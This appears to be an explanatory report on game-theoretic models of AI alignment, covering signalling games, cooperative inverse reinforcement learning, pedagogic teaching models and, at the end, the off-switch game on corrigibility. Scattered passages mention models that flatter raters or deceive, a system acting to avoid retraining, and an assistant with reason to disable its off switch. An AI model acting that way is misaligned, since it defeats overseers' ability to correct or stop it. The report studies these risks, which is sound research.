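# Game-theoretic models of people and AI systems as a basis for theories of alignment with human preferences

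## What a game model of a person and an AI system contains

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have combined the two by studying small games in which a person and an AI system are both players, and working out how each should act when the system does not know exactly what the person wants. The literature has several names for the pair (human and robot, H and R, principal and agent). This report uses "person" and "assistant" throughout.

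Researchers hope to use such games to build a theory, with proofs, of how an assistant learns a person's preferences and acts on them. The games might also be too simple to apply to real assistants. A 1969 game unrelated to AI contains most of the components of these models, along with the first serious difficulty.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis explained how words could get their meaning by convention without a prior agreement, which would itself have required words. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lays out in detail, a convention is one of several workable solutions to a recurring problem. It lasts because nobody gains by dropping it while everyone else keeps to it, as with driving on the right. In one of his examples, a helper stands behind a truck and waves the driver into a narrow parking space. *A Tree Formulation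 for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) works out this example as a full game.

A person with a draft can take the helper's place, and a writing assistant the driver's. The person wants either the errors corrected and the wording left alone, or the whole text rewritten. She can type either "tidy" or "polish". The assistant reads the word and either corrects the errors or rewrites the text. If it does what she wanted, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0.

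Only the person knows what she wants, so this is her private information. Models of this kind usually represent it as θ, the reward parameter, which the assistant has to infer. The assistant starts with a prior, which gives each possible θ a probability, and updates it to a posterior after reading the word. The person's action is typing a word, and the assistant's is editing a text. A strategy is a complete plan. The person's strategy specifies which word to type for each want, and the assistant's specifies what to do after reading each word. With two wants and two words, the person has four strategies, and the assistant also has four. The table shows the expected payoff for each pair of strategies when the two wants are equally likely. Each cell has one number because both players always get the same payoff, and "eq." marks the equilibria.

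| Person's strategy | Assistant: "tidy" → correct, "polish" → rewrite | Assistant: "tidy" → rewrite, "polish" → correct | Assistant: always correct | Assistant: always rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tidy" for corrections, "polish" for a rewrite | 1 (eq.) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "polish" for corrections, "tidy" for a rewrite | 0 | 1 (eq.) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always "tidy" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (eq.) | 0.5 (eq.) |
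| always "polish" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (eq.) | 0.5 (eq.) |

A player's best response is the strategy that does best for that player given what the other one does. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. The table has six equilibria. In two of them, the assistant can tell from the word what the person wants, and the draft always comes out right. These two differ only in which word means what. The other four are pooling equilibria, in which the person types the same word whatever she wants and the assistant does the same thing whatever it reads. Even then, neither gains by changing alone, because the person has no reason to choose her words carefully when the assistant ignores them, and the assistant learns nothing from a word that never changes.

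These two players want exactly the same thing and neither makes a mistake, but they can still stay at 0.5 forever, so a shared goal does not guarantee understanding.

Pooling equilibria are easily upset when the two wants are equally likely. A player who alone leaves a meaningful equilibrium does worse, whereas one who leaves a pooling equilibrium breaks even, so a little accidental care with words could start a shift towards meaningful communication. But if 80% of people want corrections, an assistant that always corrects earns 0.8. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms looks at populations in which successful strategies spread, and finds that unequal odds can prevent this shift. Newcomers who attend to the words earn 0.5 on average against residents whose words carry no information, less than the 0.8 that residents earn by ignoring them. Some populations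 still develop meaningful communication, but others stay stuck, more often when the odds are more unequal. This is a practical worry because an assistant that ignored what people said and always corrected them would look 80% successful.

Rewarding honest use of the signals does not remove the problem either. In Dassiou and Glycopantis's model, the helper gets nothing when his gesture was wrong, even if the driver guesses right and parks the truck. Yet each of the driver's four plans, including the one that reads every gesture backwards, still belongs to some equilibrium, so more than one convention remains possible.

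Something besides the payoffs has to determine which equilibrium the players reach. Lewis appealed to salience, meaning that one solution stands out to everybody. For words like "tidy" and "polish", ordinary English usage makes one meaning stand out, and an assistant trained on a great deal of English starts out with that usage. But usage leaves some questions open, such as how many sentences an assistant may change when someone asks it to polish a page.

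Commitment can also settle which convention the two sides follow. In a Stackelberg game, one side fixes its strategy first, and the other sees it and responds. If the assistant's maker publishes the rule that "tidy" means corrections and "polish" means a rewrite, the person's only best response is to use the words that way, and both get 1. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a nested optimisation, in which the leader picks the strategy that is best for it given the follower's best response. The formula needs a rule for cases where the follower has several best responses. It also requires that the follower has seen the commitment and believes it will hold.

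These models usually assume that the payoffs, the prior and the available strategies are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Only θ is private. This is a strong assumption to make about a person using software. Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention, and critics objected. Tyler Burge, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the case of an isolated people who believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. They follow a convention without knowing that there could be another, so conventions may need less shared knowledge than Lewis thought. Some results in game theory do require full common knowledge, however. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that players who come arbitrarily close to common knowledge can still have reason to act quite differently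 from players who have it.

### Hidden wants and choices over time

The draft game ends after one word and one edit. The standard model for longer interactions is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by its parts: states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and a probability distribution over starting states. The monograph's running example is a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds 80% of the time, entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of the best plan from the middle cell is V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, because a failed step leaves the agent where it was, so V is about 0.98.

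In a partially observable process, the decision maker cannot see the state. It gets an observation that depends on the state and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the state. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that is right 85% of the time about which of two rooms holds an object. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the probability that the object is in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The simplest model of an assistant learning what somebody wants has the same structure, with θ in place of the object's location and the person's words in place of the sensor's reports.

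The picture holds only while the person's behaviour stays fixed, like a sensor's. Garrido-Merchán argues that treating the other player as part of the environment is correct in that case but fails when both players are adjusting to each other. People do adjust to software; they learn which phrasings work. The monograph also warns that a game with shared payoffs looks like a single decision problem to a planner who controls both players, but two players who choose separately may each pick their half of a different best solution. In the table for Lewis's game, this happens when the person chooses the first row and the assistant chooses the second column, which gives a payoff of 0.

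Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for getting from behaviour to θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts from behaviour, supposes it to be good or nearly good, and searches for the rewards that would explain it. Nobody acts perfectly, so many versions assume a noisily rational person, who chooses better options more often but not always:

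P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, θ))

Here Q(a, θ) is how good action a is for a person with preferences θ, the sum runs over every action a′ open to her, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. If the right word is worth 1 to her, the wrong word is worth 0, and β is 2, then a person who wants a rewrite types "polish" with probability 0.88. An assistant that initially puts the chance that she wants a rewrite at 0.2 will raise it to 0.65 after reading "polish".

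The formula is convenient but easy to doubt. It models a person's errors as random and serious errors as rare, so it cannot describe someone who is consistently wrong about what would be good for her.

### The person as a source of data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to train many current chat assistants, uses the same model of choice but does not model the interaction as a game. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that raters pick the first answer at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This is the noisily rational model of a person with two options and β = 1, so an answer that scores one point higher is picked 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model to many of these choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high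 scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

Scores lie on a line, so they cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. For example, no three scores fit if answer A beats B two times in three, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. Cai and colleagues survey a family of game-based methods for such cases. In the most common version, the two players are policies, which are rules for producing answers. A policy succeeds if no rival wins more than half of the comparisons against it. In the example above, ignoring the drift penalty, a policy that gives A, B and C equally often succeeds because every rival wins exactly half.

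The person is not a player in that game and only supplies the comparisons that decide who won. The model gives her no strategy, no beliefs about the assistant and no payoff that depends on her answers. But a rater who knows how her choices will be used might well exaggerate, or choose in order to teach. In Lewis's terms, the developer has fixed the meaning of her signal in advance. A click on the left-hand answer counts as noisy evidence that it has the higher score, whatever she meant by clicking. Assistance games include her as a player. Both players receive her payoff, and only she knows θ.

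RLHF does not treat the assistant as a player either, and that omission explains much of the recent official interest in game theory. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out the reasoning. Current models already flatter and deceive, which the institute calls arguably evidence of strategic behaviour, and it wants alignment methods that keep working as capabilities grow. Part of the agenda concerns what a system with its own aims will choose to reveal, and whether changing the rules can get it to reveal more. It also covers how players with limited computing power differ from ideal ones, and what happens when programs can read each other's code, which makes both credible promises and collusion easier.

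Existing economic models need changes before they apply to AI systems. Most models of communication treat the sender's interests as fixed, but developers can change an AI system's interests by retraining it in response to what it did, and a system aware of this may act to avoid the change. Another example is a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that a linear contract is the best one to offer an agent whose possible actions the employer does not know. The proof assumes that no action could do the employer severe harm, and UK AISI wants a version without that assumption.

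The institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, funds some of this research. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants. Game theory is one of many areas the programme covers. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues have a grant to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what designers could do with systems that deliberately forget. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes a Canadian project in the same programme, in which Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto will look for provable guarantees where several AI agents work together. The institute had planned another round for the summer, but by August it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar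 programme in 2026 was unlikely.

### What a theory of alignment needs from a game

A game model has to supply four things to ground a theory of alignment. Even a good game-theoretic model may lack some of them.

A game model has to define success. In the draft game, success means that the person gets the edit she wanted, while in the games between policies it means not losing comparisons. An answer can win a comparison without giving the person what she wanted, for example by flattering the rater.

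The model must include a way to learn the person's preferences, θ, from what she does or types. In the draft game, this is possible only after a convention is in place. If the person is in the first row, a single word is enough to reveal what she wants, but in the third row her words reveal nothing about it, however many she types.

The model should yield a guarantee with stated conditions. A small example is that both players get 1 if the assistant commits to the first column, the person knows it, and she responds as well as she can. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the fund, argues in a statement for UK AISI that proofs are the right goal when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure from a system that searches hard for whatever scores well. However, a proof offers no protection when its conditions aren't met.

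The model therefore also has to be a fair likeness of real people and systems. Cai and colleagues concede that games may simplify moral, cultural and institutional matters, and they find firmer formal guarantees in work on preference learning than in much of the work on social interaction and long-run change. The draft game is a poor likeness, with only two wants, both known in advance, a person who knows what she wants, free messages, and an assistant with no interests of its own. But its discouraging results still hold when the game is made considerably more realistic. Adding wants and words leaves the meaningless equilibria in place, and with three or more of each, there are also equilibria in which one word is exact and another covers two different wants. Solving the problem through commitment becomes harder as wants are added, because it takes a published rule for every want, and nobody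 can list in advance everything a person might want done to a draft.

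## Theory: games in which both players want what the person wants

Most of this literature builds on a model that keeps the shared payoff and the private θ of the draft game, but lets both players act over many steps in a changing world. It developed from a simpler model in which the assistant was the only player.

### From a hidden goal to a second player

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; conference version by Fern and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal and tries to help. The goal might be to cook one of several dishes or find one of many folders on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal, which stays the same throughout an episode. The two take turns, the assistant may pass, and all rewards are measured from the person's point of view.

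The model describes the person by a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions for each state and goal. The policy doesn't have to be good. Because it is fixed, she is part of the environment, like the sensor in the earlier example, and her goal is the hidden state.

Even this problem is hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain outcome. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. But their proof relies on an unusual person, whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. So they also study an easier case, in which the person is competent on her own, accepts useful help, and is not harmed by help she doesn't need. In that case, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does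 nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of its prior over goals, which measures how uncertain it is at the start.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a player in the game, because a person with a fixed policy cannot decide to teach. The paper starts from two faults in the idea that a robot should watch people, infer their rewards and adopt them. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches its owner enjoy coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself, when it should learn to fetch her some. The second is that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. The owner would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people simply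 do the task well.

Their assistance game has eight elements. The right-hand column of the table shows what each might be in a longer version of the draft game.

| Element | What it is | In a longer draft game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world, which both players see | the text as it stands |
| A^H | the person's actions | typing a request, editing a line herself |
| A^R | the assistant's actions | changing a sentence, asking a question, waiting |
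| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how the text changes |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters | corrections only, a full rewrite, a shorter text |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | the reward that both players receive | how well the result suits her |
| P₀(s, θ) | the probabilities of the starting states and parameters, known to both | how common each want is |
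| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much sooner is better than later |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The person sees θ but the assistant does not, and θ never changes. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The assistant's policy can use the whole history of states and actions, but not the rewards, which could reveal θ. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

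Both players get more reward when the assistant knows θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the assistant to learn, even though the definition requires neither.

Economists have long studied employers and employees whose interests differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their game from that problem because an employee has desires of his own, whereas their assistant lacks only information. They argue that if anyone could write down the right reward, a programmer could put it into the assistant. This is a large assumption. The game starts with an assistant that already pursues whatever θ turns out to be, and getting a trained system to that point may take most of the effort.

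### Planning for both players at once

Both players get the same payoff, so a planner can look for the pair of policies with the highest payoff. When partners share a payoff but observe different things, finding that pair is usually very hard, because one partner's best action can depend on everything the other may have seen. Exact algorithms for the general problem take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows that the other does not.

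The proof imagines a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a kitchen. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step each player adds bread, meat, tomato or nothing. The coordinator might tell the assistant to add bread, and tell the person to add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomato if she wants soup. She then takes the action that the rule gives for her own θ.

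The coordinator is a single decision maker in a partially observable process. It cannot fully observe the pair (s, θ), so the process has |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 recipes has 10,000 hidden states. In the general problem, the hidden state must also include what each player has observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly.

The assistant therefore doesn't need to remember the history. In some optimal pair of policies, its actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the person's actions depend on these and on θ itself. The players share all information except θ, which only the person knows, and the assistant's posterior summarizes what the history reveals about θ. If two histories lead to the same state and the same posterior, the players face the same problem from then on.

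However, the assistant can compute the right posterior only if it knows the rule she is following. When she adds bread, it can rule out soup because the coordinator's rule has people who want soup add tomato. Under another rule, the same choice would be evidence of something else.

The smaller problem still has many actions, because the coordinator chooses among rules. With four possible actions for each player and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of a rule and an assistant's action. With ten recipes there are about 4.2 million, and in general there are |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R|. Malik and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids searching all these combinations. While it plans, the algorithm already has the assistant's intended response to each thing the person might do. The person knows θ, so the algorithm can compute her best action for each θ directly and only has to search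 over the assistant's four actions. It also works for an imperfect person, as long as her chances of choosing each action depend on how good that action is, as in the noisily rational model.

Both methods need the two players to share a plan before they start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ. In Lewis's game, a coordinator would pick one of the two cells worth 1 and tell both players which. Somebody who has just opened a writing program has been given no such plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that computed plans might help to train people as teachers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) replaces the coordinator with decentralised algorithms by which each player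 learns a near-optimal policy over many rounds.

### Paperclips and staples

Even when both players start with matching assumptions, the person may gain by departing from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small game about office supplies.

The person moves first and makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start. A total of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, so a person with θ near 0 cares mostly about staples.

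On its turn, the assistant will learn nothing more, and the reward is linear in θ, so it does best by acting as if θ equalled the mean m of its posterior. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), ninety paperclips are worth 90m, and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever m is. Fifty of each is the best choice when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the person gives an expert demonstration, meaning she does what is best on her own turn and ignores the assistant. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is as good as the alternatives only at exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, an assistant that expects this behaviour will infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it will infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which here is the assistant's best response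 to an expert demonstrator.

Now take a person with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples:

- Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her. The assistant then makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, and the total is 46.92.
- One of each is worth 1. The assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, and the total is 51.

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gets 50 instead of 45.9 from the assistant's.

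The same comparison shows that everybody with θ between about 0.446 and 0.554 should make one paperclip and one staple. When θ is below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. For people who prefer paperclips, making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554.

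The assistant has no reason to change its responses. If the person makes one of each, θ now lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. If the person makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still best. Each player is giving a best response to the other, so this is an equilibrium, and it does not include the expert demonstration. Even when the assistant expects expert demonstrations, giving one is not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than perform, and their simulations of robot navigation support this conclusion.

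The example proves that the effect exists, but the effect is small here. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.27, since only people who are nearly indifferent change what they do. Even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to about 69.28.

The problem of conventions remains. Suppose that people who mainly want staples make two paperclips, and that the assistant reads paperclips as a request for staples. A person with θ = 0, who places no value on paperclips, gets 90 this way. If she alone switched to making staples, she would get only 2, because the assistant would respond with 90 paperclips. So the backwards convention is also an equilibrium, and it lowers the average payoff by only about one point. What she makes herself is worth so little next to what the assistant makes that her action matters almost entirely as a signal.

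### Reading actions as chosen to inform

In the paperclips game, the person adjusted once and the assistant had no reason to adjust in response. In most games, a change in how she acts gives the assistant a reason to interpret her actions differently, which may give her a reason to change again. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for the point where these adjustments stop. They borrow the idea from research on human teaching, in which a teacher picks examples based on what the learner is likely to conclude from them, and the learner takes this into account.

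Their person is noisily rational, as in the formula given earlier, but the value Q of her action now depends on the assistant's belief b as well:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Q counts everything that will follow from her action, including what the assistant will do once it has drawn its conclusions. This makes her pedagogic, because she values an informative action for the help it brings later. The assistant is pragmatic, because it uses the same formula as the likelihood in its update:

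b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

The two formulas depend on each other. Q depends on the assistant's next belief b′, which depends on how likely her action was under each θ, which depends on Q. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which all three are consistent. Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the last step of the task.

They illustrate it with a person who wants soup and an assistant that initially thinks she wants salad. In the second turn, she waits. A literal assistant interprets her actions as if she chose them without considering what it might learn from them. It learns nothing useful from the wait and fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic assistant sees the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach at that point, and switches to soup.

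With four recipes and a uniform prior, the pair at equilibrium cooks the right meal 97% of the time when β is 5, compared with 46% for an expert demonstrator with a literal assistant. The advantage depends heavily on how reliably the person chooses. When β is 1, the figures are 29% and 24%, close to the 25% expected from picking a recipe at random. Fisac and colleagues computed all of these numbers for simulated people who behave exactly as the assistant's model predicts.

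The theory also requires the person to know roughly what the assistant currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume she can work this out from the assistant's behaviour, and they treat her misjudgements as part of the noise. There can be several equilibria, as in the draft game. Like Lewis, they expect people to settle on the one that stands out, but they leave open how a robot should take account of that.

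### A ceiling on what literal readers can learn

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) showed that for some games a few levels of reasoning are enough to reach an equilibrium. At level 0, a literal person pursues her goal as if she were alone. At level 1, a literal assistant expects a level-0 person. At level 2, a pedagogic person expects a level-1 assistant, and at level 3, a pragmatic assistant expects a level-2 person.

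Their example is a building task with four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, with the person going first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correctly placed block and loses 1 point for each misplaced one.

Let b be the assistant's prior probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose that she does. She puts her block at the side. A literal person who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the literal assistant's posterior is

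b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the posterior is only 1/3. The assistant still treats the tall shape as twice as likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the assistant would have ruled out the wide shape and completed the tall one from the side. She cannot get the wide shape whatever she does, and the same is true for any prior below 1/3.

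Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational person does not raise it, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. The ceiling exists because the best action for the wide shape is also a good action for the tall one. Such a ceiling appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person cannot correct its mistaken belief in time.

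A pedagogic person thinks about how the literal assistant will respond, and she assumes that it chooses with a little noise. Take b = 0.2 again and give the assistant a β of 1. If she puts her block at the side, it follows at the side with probability 0.34. If she puts her block on top, it follows at the side with probability 0.88. Her expected payoffs are then:

| | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
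|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to build upwards first, because that makes her meaning clear. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape. If people reliably choose their better option, a pragmatic assistant that sees a block at the side becomes certain of the wide shape and adds its own block there. If the person's choices are also noisy, with a β of 5, the assistant's posterior probability for the wide shape is about 0.71, which is still enough for it to build the right shape.

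The person has a reason to signal only because the literal assistant's responses are noisy. If she expected it to choose perfectly, she would expect 0 points from either action when she wants the wide shape and 2 from either when she wants the tall one. When the assistant's β is 10, a person who wants the wide shape expects to gain only about 0.0025 points more by putting the block at the side than by putting it on top. The theory still works if she is rational enough to act on that difference, but real people would probably not notice it.

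Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit where both players choose perfectly, one round of such best responses reaches an optimal equilibrium of the whole game under three conditions. Every goal must have at least one best signalling action, no action may be a best signal for two goals, and after any signal the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The pair then gets the same reward as a fully informed pair. No pair can do better than that, so neither player can gain by deviating.

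The block game meets the conditions, but the paperclips game does not, because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to make herself understood. In any game, the person also needs at least as many actions as there are goals, and the paperclips game has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ. Similarly, someone who can only place a block at the side or on top cannot tell the assistant in one move which of ten shapes she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such partial signals to later work.

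Their method does offer an answer to which convention the players will reach. Both players start reasoning from what a literal person would do, and this shared starting point gives each action its meaning. They still need to agree on when to stop reasoning, because the pragmatic assistant interprets a block at the side correctly only if the person is pedagogic.

### When people do not teach as expected

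In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether a person is deliberately teaching it. In one example, a person shows a robot a route to teach it whether it may cross the grass. If crossing is allowed, a literal person is as likely to take the pavement as the grass, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, confidently concludes that the grass is forbidden when it sees her on the pavement. That conclusion is much too strong if she is a literal person who happened to take the pavement.

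They prove that in any game with a shared payoff U, the four combinations of person and assistant rank as follows:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The person comes first in each pair. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person. The inequalities hold even if people aren't rational, as long as their teaching is no worse than not teaching. So mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is never better, and often worse, than mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one.

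The next table shows the average payoff in the block game when one person in five wants the wide shape and both assistants always take the action that looks best to them.

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2 |
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal assistant fails everyone who wants the wide shape and nobody else. When paired with literal people, the pragmatic assistant serves everyone who wants the wide shape but fails half of those who want the tall shape, the ones who started at the side.

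A designer who cares most about the worst case should choose the literal assistant, which never averages less than 1.6. Milli and Dragan have this kind of safety in mind. But their ranking does not settle which assistant is better on average, since that depends on how many people are pedagogic and on how much the choice of assistant matters for each kind of person. In the block game, the pragmatic assistant has the higher average once more than half of the people are pedagogic.

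To study real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues had run with sixty online participants. Each participant moved through a grid of tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own route. Others were told that another person would watch their route and then act in a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded routes to a literal and a pragmatic assistant and measured how often each picked the true reward function.

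As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal assistant did with participants who were trying to teach. When participants were trying to teach, however, the literal assistant was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data show no sign of the expected advantage for the pragmatic assistant, even though the model of teaching came from cognitive science and its parameters had been tuned to these same demonstrations.

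Part of the explanation is that people varied. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who had reason to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who did not. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people teach, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal assistant's accuracy hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant would still have been the more accurate of the two, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways, which the paper does not identify.

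A model that predicts people's behaviour better does not necessarily help an assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour. It was far better at predicting the routes of participants who were trying to teach, but the pragmatic assistant was no more accurate when it used this model. They also construct a case with two possible wants, three possible demonstrations and nine observations, in which better prediction makes inference worse. One model makes the observed demonstrations four times as probable as the other does, but the chance of getting all nine wants right is 1/8 (0.125) with the better predictor and 4/27 (about 0.15) with the worse one. An assistant needs to know how behaviour differs between people with different wants, and a model can get that wrong while predicting behaviour well overall.

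Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, however accurate the model of the person is, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the result. They are right about control in the block game. With a prior of 0.2 and a literal assistant, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it by any action. With a pragmatic assistant, she can get either shape if she knows how it will interpret her actions. Someone who does not know this may get the wrong shape by starting the tall one at the side. So the reply doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, who measured how often the assistant guesses right about people as they are.

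The argument for control is stronger if people can learn how their assistant interprets their behavior, but neither paper tests whether they can. The sixty participants never saw how an assistant interpreted their routes, so they could not adjust. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their theory by computing beliefs in the block game, without human participants. Milli and Dragan suggest instead making assistants easier for people to teach. They think simpler assistants, including literal ones, may be better for this reason.

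## Theory: when an assistant should defer to a person

In the games so far, the person can influence the assistant only through what it infers about θ, and she has no way to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), who also defined the assistance game, gave her an off switch and asked whether the assistant would disable it. They worried that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

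### Act, wait or switch off

The assistant moves first and has a single action in mind. Suppose a writing assistant could send a draft to the publisher. Sending is worth U to the person, who knows U. The assistant has only a probability distribution over U. It has three choices:

- It can act, which means sending the draft without giving her a chance to object. Both players get U.
- It can switch itself off, and both get 0.
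- It can wait, which means telling her what it intends and letting her decide. If she lets it go ahead, both get U. If she switches it off, both get 0.

A rational person lets the assistant go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). This is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0 for every possible value of U, so its average is at least as large as both averages:

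E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the assistant can do by deciding alone. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant assigns some probability to sending being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Sending the draft at once yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting yields 8 on average, because she lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones. The assistant therefore gains 4 by waiting, even though it is 80% sure that sending the draft would help.

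The argument works only if her decision is linked to U. If lightning switched the assistant off at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a classic theorem that free information never makes a single decision maker worse off on average. Here the information is whether U is positive or negative.

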